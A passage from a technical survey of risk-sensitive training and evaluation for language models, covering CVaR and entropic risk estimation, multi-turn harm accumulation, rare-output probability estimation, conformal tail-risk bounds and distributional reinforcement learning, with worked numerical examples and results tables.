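| SACPO | 62.5% | 83.0% | 22.9% | 51.9% |
| RSA, entropic | 68.7% | 91.0% | 30.8% | 59.9% |
| RSA, CVaR | 68.8% | 81.0% | 49.1% | 64.5% |
| Flag every record | 65.1% | 100% | 0% | 48.3% |

Flagging every record as unsafe would give a higher F1 than SACPO or either version of Ra-DPO. Both versions of RSA beat that baseline, but only by about 3.6 points. The two RSA versions differ more in accuracy than in F1. The CVaR version is the best classifier in the table, while the entropic version gets nearly the same F1 largely by flagging more records. Better risk recognition could be useful in a monitor, but it is weak evidence that the model would cause less harm over several turns of its own conversation.

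### How harm builds up over turns

Even a small chance of failure per turn can become large over a conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) studies safety guarantees against users who try to make a model misbehave. If the model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe in each turn, whatever happened in earlier turns, its chance of staying safe for 10 turns is at least 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. For 20 turns, it is at least about 36%. No better guarantee is possible without further assumptions about how conversations develop, because some systems stay safe with exactly these probabilities.

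These figures are worst-case bounds. In tests on six language models, observed safety rates were higher than the paper's improved bounds, in some cases by 30 percentage points. The formal guarantee covers only small changes to the wording of messages, but a persistent user can change much more.

The same arithmetic affects the choice of alpha. If policy B's failures were independent, its rate of one in 10,000 responses would become about one in 500 conversations of 20 turns. A tail of 0.01% of responses therefore covers a different amount of harm than a tail of 0.01% of conversations. In practice, failures are unlikely to be independent, since one concession in a conversation may make the next more likely. Harm would then be concentrated in fewer but worse conversations, and a tail measured over single responses would miss that concentration.

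In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from models that process both images and text. Before safety training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 56.2 for safety on single-turn tests and 24.7 on conversations of up to 10 turns. The two sets of tests use different prompts and scoring rules, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of extra turns. They then trained the model on live conversations in which a second model, the tutor, wrote each new user message in response to the first model's replies. The single-turn score rose to 87.9 and the multi-turn score to 64.9.

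Their reward for a conversation is

λ · (score of the worst turn) + (1 − λ) · (average score over turns)

This prevents several good turns from offsetting a bad one, as they could in an average over turns. But training maximizes the expected value of this reward, so good conversations can still offset a terrible one.

To make this a tail objective, a developer would have to take the CVaR across conversations, either of the worst turn or of the total cost. RA-RLHF, risk-conditioned RLHF and RAD apply their risk measures to single responses, RSA applies its own to token probabilities, and SaFeR-Steer averages over conversations. None of them trains against the worst fraction of whole conversations, but the components needed to do so exist. A tutor model can simulate users who react to the model's replies, the threshold form of CVaR gives a valid gradient, and the redistributed costs show which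 turn caused a conversation to exceed its cost limit.

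## How many samples the tail requires

Training estimates a risk measure from batches of sampled responses, and a rare harm may be missing from most batches. Policy A's harm (a cost of 10 in 1% of responses) appears in about 99.4% of batches of 512 responses, but policy B's harm (a cost of 1000 in 0.01%) appears in only about 5%. No risk measure computed from the other 95% can reflect policy B's harm. Even for policy A, CVaR at alpha = 1% is estimated from only about five responses per batch.

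### The error in a batch estimate

When a developer estimates CVaR from a large number n of independent responses, the variance of the estimate is about

[s² + (1 − alpha) · (CVaR − VaR)²] / (n · alpha)

where s² is the variance of the costs within the worst fraction alpha. This follows from the threshold form of CVaR. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, give an equivalent formula.

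For entropic risk, the delta method treats the logarithm as a straight line near the true value, which gives

Var(exp(θZ)) / (n · θ² · E[exp(θZ)]²)

The table applies both formulas to a batch of 512. The last two rows show how many responses would bring the standard deviation down to 10% of the true value.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at alpha = 1% | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 4.4 | 44 |
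| Entropic risk at θ = 0.01 | 0.105 | 116 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.046 | 304 |
| Responses needed, CVaR | 9,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Responses needed, entropic risk | 9,900 | 350,000 |

The formulas are rough here because they work best when costs vary smoothly, and each of these policies has only two possible costs. Exactly 1% of Policy A's responses are harmful, so its estimated CVaR cannot exceed 10. An exact calculation gives an average estimate of 8.3 and a standard deviation of 2.3.

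For policy B, the CVaR formula gives the right standard deviation, but the estimate is 0 in 95% of batches and about 195 when one disaster appears, so the estimates don't cluster around 10. The entropic estimate is 0 without a disaster and 378 with one. Its average is about 19, far below the true 116, because the logarithm compresses the rare high values. With small batches, the entropic estimate can therefore make a policy look safer on average than it is.

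CVaR is hard to estimate mostly because policy B's disaster is rare, and the mean is hard to estimate for the same reason. For a single kind of harm with a frequency p below alpha, the squared relative error of either estimate from n samples is about 1/(n · p), whatever alpha is. A smaller alpha makes CVaR harder to estimate mainly when costs vary smoothly, because fewer samples then fall in the tail.

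For spectral measures, the variance depends on the square of the weight. Chen and colleagues' general formula gives, for a single harm L with frequency p,

w(1 − p)² · L² · p · (1 − p) / n

The square-root distortion has a weight of 50 at the level of policy B's disaster, so its estimate from 512 responses has a standard deviation of 22, while the true risk is 10. The flatter power weighting with λ = 2 is much less noisy, but it is not steep enough to separate policy B from policy A.

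Chen and colleagues' theorem requires weights with an upper limit, but the weights of the square-root and Wang distortions have none. If costs follow an exponential distribution, the formula gives an infinite variance for the square-root distortion and for any steeper proportional hazard distortion.

### How sample requirements grow

A standard CVaR policy gradient trains only on the worst fraction alpha of its samples, so it needs about 1/alpha times as many samples as ordinary training. Greenberg et al. (2022) prove in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the gradient's variance by a factor of at least 1/alpha, if the tail's threshold were known exactly.

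For nested entropic risk, the requirement can grow exponentially. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, study problems with S states, M actions and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, which convert directly to costs. A simulator supplies a random next state for any state and action. Each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so the effective horizon is H = 1/(1 − γ). Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples that suffices to estimate the lowest achievable risk to within ε is

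S · M · H² · exp(θH) / (θ² · ε²)

An earlier lower bound has the same exponential term and lacks only the factor H². The best previous upper bound had an exponential term of exp(2θH). Finding a good policy can take up to H² times as many samples as estimating a policy's risk.

With θ = 1, doubling the horizon H from 10 to 20 raises the exponential term from about 22,000 to 485 million. For the mean, the best possible bound grows as H³, so doubling H multiplies it by only eight. The first term is exponential because an outcome with a total cost of H can dominate the risk even if its probability is only about exp(−θH), and seeing such an outcome once takes about exp(θH) samples.

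*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves that learning from a fixed set of past data also requires exponentially many samples in the worst case. The number rises further if the data rarely include the situations the best policy would encounter and the actions it would take in them.

These results apply to worst cases with finitely many states, so they don't predict how many conversations a language model needs. They do suggest keeping θ times the largest possible total cost fairly small. For policy B at θ = 0.01, that product is already 10.

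### Why tail-only training ignores successes

Training only on the worst outcomes can also hide better strategies. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success" and illustrate it with a maze. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. The short path crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard deducts a random number of points that averages 32. The long path avoids the guard and has the best CVaR at alpha = 5%.

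A standard CVaR method failed to learn the long path. During training, the simulated agent took this path in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but those episodes were never among the worst 5%. In most updates, the worst episodes were those in which the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal. They all scored the same, so none was worse than the threshold and the gradient was zero.

Greenberg and colleagues bound the chance of escaping this trap. Suppose a fraction b of outcomes, larger than alpha, ties for the worst cost. In k updates with N episodes each, the chance of receiving any training signal is at most

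k · exp(−2N · (b − alpha)²)

With b = 25%, alpha = 5%, N = 400 and a million updates, the chance is below one in 10 million.

The same can happen to a language model scored pass or fail. If a quarter of its responses fail, CVaR at alpha = 5% is at its maximum, and small improvements don't change it. Policy A has this problem at alpha = 0.5%, because 1% of its responses tie for the worst cost. Only batches of 512 that contain one or two harmful responses, about 11% of them, would provide any signal.

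### CeSoR and hard-case sampling

Greenberg and colleagues' method, CeSoR, combines extra sampling of difficult cases with the gradual schedule that RA-RLHF later borrowed. It requires some control over the training conditions, such as how often the guard is present. Each round works as follows:

1. Sample 20% of the episodes under the original conditions and 80% under conditions adjusted to be harder.
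2. Give each episode a weight equal to the probability of its conditions under the original distribution divided by their probability under the adjusted one. Clip the weights to between 1/5 and 5.
3. Use the episodes from the original conditions to estimate where the tail begins.
4. Refit the adjusted conditions to those that produced the worst outcomes.
5. Update the policy on the worst fraction of episodes. This fraction falls steadily from 100% to alpha over the first 80% of training, then stays there.

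CeSoR learned the long path through the maze. The policy trained with only the schedule learned the short path, because that path has the better average return, and the policy trained with only the hard cases still failed to learn from successful runs. In a driving simulation at alpha = 1%, the car ahead braked hard in 0.2% of its actions. CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines and avoided the rare accidents that occurred under ordinary training. In a server-allocation task, it normally used five servers and added more during peaks, while the standard CVaR method always used eight.

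RA-RLHF doesn't include the hard-case sampling. The maze result suggests that this omission could matter when the policy with the best average differs greatly from the one with the best tail. For a language model, the conditions would naturally be the prompts.

### Importance weights

Step 2 of CeSoR is an example of importance sampling, which makes rare cases more common in the sample and then corrects for the change. Suppose all of policy B's disasters come from 0.1% of prompts, on which it fails 10% of the time. A developer could draw half the batch from these prompts and give each response to them a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. A batch of 512 would then contain about 26 disasters instead of 0.05. Estimating the mean cost with a standard deviation of 10% of its value would take about 1,900 responses instead of a million.

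The benefit depends on knowing which prompts are dangerous. A disaster from an ordinary prompt would have a weight of about 2, so a single one would dominate the estimate. Clipping the weights to CeSoR's limits would also distort the estimate, because it would raise the weight of 0.002 to 0.2 and count each disaster with that weight 100 times too heavily, although that at least errs towards caution.

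Changing the mix of prompts doesn't help if the harm is equally rare on every prompt. The developer would then have to sample responses from a more dangerous model and weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the dangerous one. This weight is the product of the ratios for each token, so if every token were 10% more likely under the original model, a 100-token response would have a weight of about 14,000.

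### Return capping

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the good outcomes in training but stops rewarding further improvement in them. It caps high rewards, which for costs means raising every cost Z below a threshold C to C. If C is the VaR of the policy with the lowest CVaR, minimizing E[max(Z, C)] also minimizes CVaR.

The threshold form gives a short proof. For any policy,

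CVaR ≤ C + (1/alpha) · E[max(Z − C, 0)]

The best policy makes the two sides equal, so no policy can have a smaller right side. Any other policy that minimizes the right side must therefore have an equally low CVaR. Minimizing the right side is the same as minimizing E[max(Z, C)], because C is fixed.

The best policy's VaR is unknown, so Mead and colleagues approach it gradually. After each update, they move C part of the way towards the VaR of the latest batch. When the outcomes are costs, they also cap C, for example at a value based on the CVaR of a policy that does nothing. This keeps C below the cost of the worst failures, so training still has a signal when many failures tie. For a language model, the natural equivalent would be a policy that refuses every request.

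In a harder version of the guarded maze at alpha = 5%, return capping found the best path in all six training runs. A version of PPO trained only on the tail found it in two, and the standard CVaR gradient found it in none. In a betting game with an 80% chance of winning each bet, the standard gradient learned to bet nothing, while return capping learned a better policy.

Choosing the limit on C can be difficult. In the maze, the theoretically recommended limit, the VaR of the best policy, performed worst because training settled on the short path. In a lunar landing simulation, Mead and colleagues based the limit on an ordinary policy, which took another 400,000 steps to train. Capping could help with common failures, but it can't add a disaster to a batch that doesn't contain one.

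### Extrapolating the tail

Another remedy is to estimate the rare tail from more common outcomes. Extreme value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the far tails of many distributions approach one of a few standard shapes. A developer could fit one of these shapes to the worst tenth of outcomes and extend it to the worst 0.01%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Suppose the worst tenth of costs exceed a threshold by 1 on average. If the excess has an exponential tail, CVaR at alpha = 0.01% is 7.9 above the threshold. If it has a moderately heavy tail (a generalized Pareto distribution with shape 0.3), CVaR is 24 above the threshold. Neither fit would work for Policy B, because all its responses other than the disaster have a cost of 0 and give no sign that the disaster is possible.

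Jones and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring elicitation probabilities, which can be above zero even if no sampled answer is dangerous. Their forecasts work as follows:

1. Measure each test prompt's elicitation probability p.
2. Convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
3. For the ten highest scores, fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that reach it.
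4. Extend the line to the larger number of prompts expected in use.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts begins at a probability of one in a million and the top 0.1% at one in 10,000. The line then predicts that the top 0.01% begins at a probability of about 0.2% and the top 0.001% at about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their base versions. They forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000. The method underestimated the danger in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a log-normal distribution.

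Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which requires a single pass through the model. Harmful answers can take many other forms, and estimating their total probability requires repeated sampling. In a smaller test that did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right three quarters of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

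The results are encouraging for evaluating a finished model, but a forecast of how often harm occurs doesn't show how severe it is, so it can't replace an estimate of CVaR.

### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied even rarer events in a simpler setting. It estimated how often a small language model would rank a particular token first when given random inputs. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

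"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares two ways to estimate how often a model produces a particular rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token, then weights the results to correct for the search. Activation extrapolation models the distribution of the network's internal values without finding such an input. The better version of activation extrapolation splits each set of internal values into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. If the parts are independent, 65,536 real samples provide about 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

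Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. Wu and Hilton are still interested in activation extrapolation because it could lead to new training methods. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, since both depend on finding bad inputs. Training it to lower an estimate based on its internal values might reduce the risk of failures that no search has found.

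*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) breaks the rare event into a series of more common ones. The method starts with a set of internal values, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability of the rare event. For example, eight stages that each keep 10% give a probability of one in 100 million.

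When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method did better than Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate when the harm is severe.

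All these experiments used models with at most four layers and single-token outputs. Harm from a current model usually depends on a long response or a series of actions, so the methods are still far from providing a training objective.

### Conformal bounds on tail risk

Conformal methods use a set of labeled examples to choose a safety setting with a statistical guarantee. Chen and colleagues apply the idea to filtering a language model's responses:

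1. Generate several responses to each calibration prompt, and collect both human and automatic harm scores.
2. For each possible cutoff on the automatic score, find the worst human score among the responses that pass.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these worst scores across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the loosest cutoff at which this upper bound, and the bound for every stricter cutoff, stays below the target.

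In use, the system samples responses until one passes the cutoff, or declines to answer. The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer is inaccurate, but a poor scorer makes the system reject more responses.

The test used Llama 2 7B and 10,000 prompts. An existing toxicity classifier replaced the human raters, and a deliberately biased version of it provided the automatic scores. The method kept CVaR below the target at alphas of 50%, 25% and 10%, and required less sampling than two bounds that were more conservative. These alphas are too large to test protection against rare harm.

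The guarantee holds only as the number of calibration prompts becomes large, and only for prompts from the same distribution. One of the conservative bounds, based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, holds for any sample size. But with the 6,000 calibration prompts used here, its margin at 95% confidence is about 1.8 percentage points. At alpha = 1%, that margin is wider than the tail itself, so the bound would have to be calculated as if the entire tail had the maximum score.

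*Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson et al., 2025) extends conformal control to a family of measures that includes CVaR and entropic risk. The method adds one imaginary example with the highest possible loss to the calibration set and requires the estimated risk to stay within the cap. Suppose the highest loss is 1000, alpha is 1% and the cap on CVaR is 10. Because of the imaginary example, meeting the cap then takes at least 9,999 real calibration examples, even if all of them are harmless.

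The guarantee averages over possible calibration sets. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 10,000 responses needs about 30,000 independent responses in which it never occurs.

Yeh and colleagues also include the safety setting in training. They use part of each batch to choose the setting and the rest to improve the model's performance under it. On tumor images and battery storage, this method met the risk limits and had better average performance than adjusting a finished model. They didn't test it on language models.

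### Checking a risk forecast

Developers also need a way to check whether a reported risk is accurate. A risk measure is elicitable if some scoring rule, applied to a forecast and the outcomes that follow, has its lowest expected score when the forecast is correct. Squared error is such a rule for the mean. VaR is also elicitable, as is entropic risk, for which the Itakura–Saito loss described earlier is suitable.

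Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that CVaR isn't elicitable on its own. If one forecast has the lowest expected score for two distributions, it must also have the lowest for any mixture of them, because its expected score for the mixture is a weighted average of its expected scores for the two. Policies B and F both have a CVaR of 10 at alpha = 1%, but their equal mixture has a CVaR of 14.95. So no scoring rule can give the correct CVaR a lower expected score than any other forecast for all three.

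In 2016, Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved that CVaR is elicitable together with VaR. If CVaR is positive, one suitable score for a forecast VaR of η and CVaR of v, after a cost of z, is

[η + max(z − η, 0)/alpha] / v + log v

The expression in brackets averages to the threshold form, whose minimum is CVaR, so the expected score is lowest when η is VaR and v is CVaR. A network that predicts CVaR during training can therefore learn from this loss if it also predicts VaR.

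Even a valid scoring rule needs enough outcomes to identify the better forecast. Suppose two forecasters agree that policy B's VaR at alpha = 1% is 0, but one correctly gives a CVaR of 10 and the other gives 0.1. In the 95% of batches without a disaster, the wrong forecast gets the better score. The developer would need about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing a disaster, which would reveal the error.

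## What distributional reinforcement learning has shown

If a critic predicts only VaR and CVaR at one alpha, a developer who wants a different risk measure has to train another critic. Distributional reinforcement learning avoids this by training the critic to predict the whole distribution of future costs, from which a developer can calculate any risk measure. Researchers have tested the idea mainly on video games, trading and small simulations. Learning a distribution often improves training, but using it to make cautious choices has proved harder than it first seemed.

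### Predicting quantiles instead of the mean

Let Z(H, y) be the remaining cost if the policy gives the response y to the conversation H. An ordinary critic predicts the average of Z. A distributional critic predicts its quantiles, using the distributional Bellman equation:

Z(H, y) = c + Z(H′, Y′), in distribution

Here c is the cost of the turn, H′ is the conversation after the user replies, and Y′ is the policy's next response. "In distribution" means that both sides take each value with the same probability.

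To learn the quantile at level u, the critic makes a prediction v and compares it with an outcome z. The quantile loss is

u · (z − v) if z is above v, and (1 − u) · (v − z) otherwise

At u = 0.99, a prediction that is one unit too low has 99 times the loss of one that is one unit too high. The expected loss is lowest when a fraction u of the outcomes are at or below v, so v is the u-quantile. The critic can learn before the conversation ends by using c plus its own predictions for the next turn as the outcomes.

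Many critics predict a fixed number of quantiles, N, at levels spaced evenly from 1/(2N) to 1 − 1/(2N). With 100 quantiles, the highest level is 99.5%, which is high enough to capture the 1% of policy A's responses that have a cost of 10. Policy B has a cost of 1000 in only 0.01% of responses, so all 100 of its quantiles are 0, and even a perfectly trained critic would predict no harm. The critic would need more than 5,000 quantiles for the highest level to reach policy B's harmful responses.

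### Risk-averse play in Atari games

In *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) replaced the fixed grid with a network that takes the level u as an input. They trained it on randomly drawn levels, so it can predict the quantile at any level.

In the main test, on 57 Atari video games, the agent chose actions by the mean of the predicted distribution. Its median score was 218%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. A version with a fixed grid reached 193%, and DQN, an older method that predicts only the mean, reached 79%. Predicting a distribution can therefore raise scores even when the agent ignores risk.

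To make the agent risk-averse, they changed only the levels it averages. For CVaR at alpha = 10%, the agent draws 32 levels from the worst tenth, averages the predictions for each possible action, and takes the action with the best average. They compared several weightings on six games:

- Two risk-averse policies scored much higher than the risk-neutral one on Asterix and Assault. The more cautious of the two, CVaR at alpha = 10%, lost some performance on Q*bert and Space Invaders.
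- A risk-seeking Wang weighting did significantly worse than the risk-neutral policy on three of the six games.
- The prospect-theory weighting performed almost the same as the risk-neutral policy.

Dabney and colleagues also defined a power weighting but didn't discuss how it performed.

The prospect-theory result doesn't test prospect theory, because the agent gives extreme outcomes less weight, whereas prospect theory gives them more. In prospect theory, people treat a 1% chance as if it were larger, about 3.6% with the parameter used here. The agent applies the formula for this adjustment to the quantile levels it draws, so a draw at the 1% level becomes one at the 3.6% level. The worst 3.6% of outcomes then receive only 1% of the weight. Dabney and colleagues note that this weighting reduces the effect of the tails.

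All the results are average scores, so they don't show whether risk aversion made very bad games rarer. Dabney and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may have helped by keeping the agent alive longer, which raises the average score in many games.

### Why greedy CVaR optimizes neither static nor nested risk

At each step, this greedy agent takes the action with the best CVaR from that point on, and its critic estimates returns on the assumption that the agent will keep choosing this way. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) showed that this rule can miss the best policy for both static and nested CVaR.

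The proof uses two small examples, which can be adapted to the earlier conversation about medicines. In the adapted version, alpha is 10%, one conversation in ten turns sensitive, and answering the sensitive question has a 10% chance of a cost of 20.

In one example, the model chooses after the conversation has turned sensitive. It can refuse, with a loss of 3, or answer. In the other, it chooses at the first message. It can decline to discuss medicines at all, with a guaranteed loss of 3, or discuss them and answer whatever follows.

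| | Greedy rule | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice after the sensitive question | Refuse (3 against 20) | Answer (2 against 3) | Refuse (3 against 20) |
| Choice at the first message | Take part (2 against 3) | Take part (2 against 3) | Decline (3 against 20) |

The greedy rule matches static CVaR at the first message and nested CVaR at later ones, because it scores each choice only by the outcomes that are still possible. A policy that uses the rule for both the first message and later ones may therefore optimize neither objective.

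### Lim and Malik's moving threshold

Lim and Malik repaired the rule for static CVaR with a threshold that moves during the episode:

1. At the first turn, choose the response with the lowest CVaR, and set a threshold s to the VaR of its predicted cost.
2. After each turn, subtract the turn's cost from s.
3. At each later turn, choose the response with the lowest expected excess, E[max(Z − s, 0)], calculated from the predicted quantiles.

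In the first example, s starts at 0 and stays at 0 because the first turn has no cost. After the sensitive question, the expected excess is 3 for refusing and 2 for answering, so the model answers, as static CVaR requires.

The threshold works like Bäuerle and Ott's budget, but the critic doesn't take it as an input. The critic learns one distribution for each state and action, so the guarantee covers only problems where the best action depends on the current state alone. This excludes many control problems, but it is less restrictive for a language model, whose state is the whole conversation, because the text usually determines the costs so far and therefore the threshold.

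Lim and Malik proved that, under further conditions, their learning rule leaves the correct distribution unchanged. They left open whether training always reaches it. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) criticizes this gap and the restriction to CVaR. It proposes an alternative, Trajectory Q-Learning, which has a convergence proof and supports other risk measures.

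In Lim and Malik's simplest test, an agent chose three times between a reward averaging 1 with a standard deviation of 1 and a reward averaging 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Over three independent choices, good and bad luck partly cancel, so the riskier option has the higher static CVaR once alpha is a little over 60%. Under the greedy rule, the agent evaluates the last choice on its own and takes the safer option until alpha is a little over 80%. The moving threshold gave a better CVaR than the greedy rule at every alpha tested.

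It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options, in tests on real prices of ten large US companies from 2016 to 2019. The advantage was largest at small alphas.

On Asterix, with alpha at 25%, the greedy policy had a lower average score and a worse CVaR than the risk-neutral policy, and the policy with the moving threshold had the best CVaR overall. In the earlier Atari experiment, however, greedy risk aversion helped on the same game. The two experiments used different amounts of training, and Lim and Malik measured discounted scores, which give more weight to the start of the game. They also trained only three policies per method, so their Asterix comparison is not decisive.

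### What dynamic programming can optimize exactly

Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, studied which risk measures dynamic programming can optimize given the full distribution of returns at every state. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last step and chooses the best action at each state. For tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, they proved that the only continuous measures it can always optimize are the mean, entropic risk (including its risk-seeking form), and measures that rank policies in the same order as one of these.

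The proof identifies two requirements. The best action in one state can't depend on what would have happened in other states, which gives the independence axiom. It also can't depend on costs that have already occurred, so adding a constant to every cost must not reverse a preference. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, a continuous measure that meets the first requirement ranks policies by an expected utility. The second requirement then leaves only linear and exponential utilities.

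This is nearly the same answer as Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem, reached from the question of what an algorithm can compute instead of which preferences are consistent. It also means that a distributional critic doesn't extend the list of measures that this kind of method can optimize. Entropic risk needs only one number per state:

V(H) = min over responses of (1/θ) log E[exp(θ(c + V(H′)))]

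With discounting, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, so θ must also be multiplied by γ at each step.

The theorem doesn't rule out tracking a budget for static CVaR, because the budget changes the state and turns the problem into minimizing an average. It also concerns finding the best policy, not evaluating a given one. For a fixed policy, a distributional critic can estimate CVaR, and Marthe and colleagues bound the error from using N quantiles over T steps by

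T² · R / (2 · N · alpha)

where R is the range of possible costs at each step. For a conversation of 20 turns that each cost between 0 and 1, with 200 quantiles and alpha = 1%, the bound is 100, although the total can't exceed 20. Guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take 20,000 quantiles. In a test with up to 70 steps, the actual errors grew with the square of the number of steps, as the bound predicts, but were several times smaller.

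### Static spectral measures

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, extended the repair to spectral measures. Each of the CVaRs that make up a spectral measure has its own threshold. If the thresholds η₁, η₂ and so on stay fixed, the measure becomes the average of a function of the total cost Z:

h(Z) = Σ wᵢ · [ηᵢ + max(Z − ηᵢ, 0)/alphaᵢ]

where wᵢ is the weight on the CVaR at alphaᵢ. Their method, QR-SRM, alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to minimize the average of h, giving the policy the running total as an extra input. It then resets the thresholds to the quantiles that the critic predicts at the start of the episode.

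With exact calculations, no round worsens the objective, but the method can stop at a poor policy. Suppose alpha is 10%, one policy has a loss of 50 in 9% of cases and 0 otherwise, and another always has a loss of 10. Training that starts from the first policy sets the threshold at 0. The average excess over that threshold is 4.5 for the first policy and 10 for the second, so training keeps the first, even though its CVaR is 45 and the second's is 10. For a single CVaR, a developer can try every starting threshold. Moghimi and Ku consider this impractical for a general spectrum, which has many thresholds.

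The method was tested on a simulated asset whose price tends to return to its average and on a lunar lander in random wind. The table shows average returns, so higher is better. CVaR uses alpha = 20%. Figures in parentheses are standard deviations across training runs.

| Training objective | Trading, mean | Trading, worst fifth | Lander, mean | Lander, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard method | 1.40 (0.09) | −1.76 (0.27) | 32.7 (9.0) | −24.8 (23.4) |
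| Mean, QR-SRM | 1.43 (0.03) | −1.36 (0.09) | 27.4 (12.9) | −8.1 (17.4) |
| CVaR, greedy | 0.40 (0.04) | −0.17 (0.03) | 18.5 (22.1) | −18.8 (31.7) |
| CVaR, earlier static method | 0.64 (0.06) | −0.27 (0.03) | 11.9 (6.7) | −19.1 (4.2) |
| CVaR, QR-SRM | 0.56 (0.08) | −0.21 (0.04) | 22.3 (12.7) | −13.5 (14.5) |
| Half mean, half CVaR, QR-SRM | 1.11 (0.08) | −0.68 (0.19) | 31.7 (11.2) | −2.9 (20.6) |

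In the trading task, every CVaR method greatly improved the worst fifth of outcomes but lowered the mean. The greedy rule did slightly better in the tail than the two static methods, so its theoretical flaw doesn't always matter in practice. It did matter at alpha = 50%, where the greedy rule averaged 0.14 over the worst half of outcomes, compared with 0.27 for QR-SRM and 0.28 for the earlier static method.

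On the lander, the mixed objective did best in the tail, ahead of the policies trained on CVaR alone. Even QR-SRM trained on the mean did better in the tail than QR-SRM trained on CVaR. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to blindness to success, the problem that CeSoR and return capping address. Putting some weight on the mean may be a simpler remedy, but the spread between runs is as large as most of the differences between methods.

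They also show how the policy's caution changes during an episode. In one example, the objective combines CVaRs at alphas of 40% and 80%. The policy then behaves as if the alphas were 50% and 87% after a first step that makes the worst outcomes more likely, and 25% and 70% after the alternative first step. So the policy becomes less cautious when the worst outcomes become more likely, like the chatbot that answered a dangerous question once an earlier mistake had used up its budget.

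### Other repairs and a 2026 comparison

Distributional dynamic programming solves the problem more generally. The 2025 paper *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* adds to the state a quantity called stock, which tracks past rewards. Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024) explain in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* that the 2025 paper identifies conditions under which the best policy needs only the current state and the stock. Muni and colleagues note that a distributional method published in 2026 by Bäuerle and others also handles static risk, but gives a learning signal only at the end of an episode.

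Yu and colleagues use a critic that estimates the distribution of total cost after each action, and they use this distribution to calculate a policy gradient rather than to choose actions. The method calculates how the distribution shifts when the policy makes an action slightly more likely, then uses that shift to calculate how CVaR changes. They prove that training reaches a policy whose CVaR gradient is close to zero, though it may not be the best policy. On a small grid beside a cliff, the method found the best policies with far fewer samples than an ordinary CVaR gradient.

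Their critic assigns a probability to each cost in a fixed set, instead of estimating the cost at each of a fixed set of quantile levels. This suits rare harms better, because the critic can assign a probability of 0.01% to a cost of 1000 even if the set contains only a few dozen costs. But the developer has to know in advance how large the costs can be.

*Beyond Expected Value* (2026) tested a distributional critic with PPO in a simulation of conservation planning. Replacing the ordinary critic with an implicit quantile network improved both results and training efficiency. Adding a CVaR objective did not help, because the simulated disturbances produced too little variation in outcomes. A CVaR objective could likewise fail to help a language model if its training prompts rarely led to severe failures.

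### Distributional critics in language model fine-tuning

At least two recent methods use distributional critics to fine-tune language models. In *DVPO*, Zhu, Xi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, on deliberately unreliable rewards. For the mathematics and science tasks, for example, they treated the majority answer among five of the model's own attempts as correct.

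The DVPO critic predicts 200 quantiles of the future reward at every token. Extra loss terms narrow the low tail and widen the high tail. The table shows average accuracy on the same seven mathematics and science benchmarks after training in either subject, and the average score on customer dialogues.

| | Trained on science | Trained on mathematics | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.6% | 34.6% | 86.3% |
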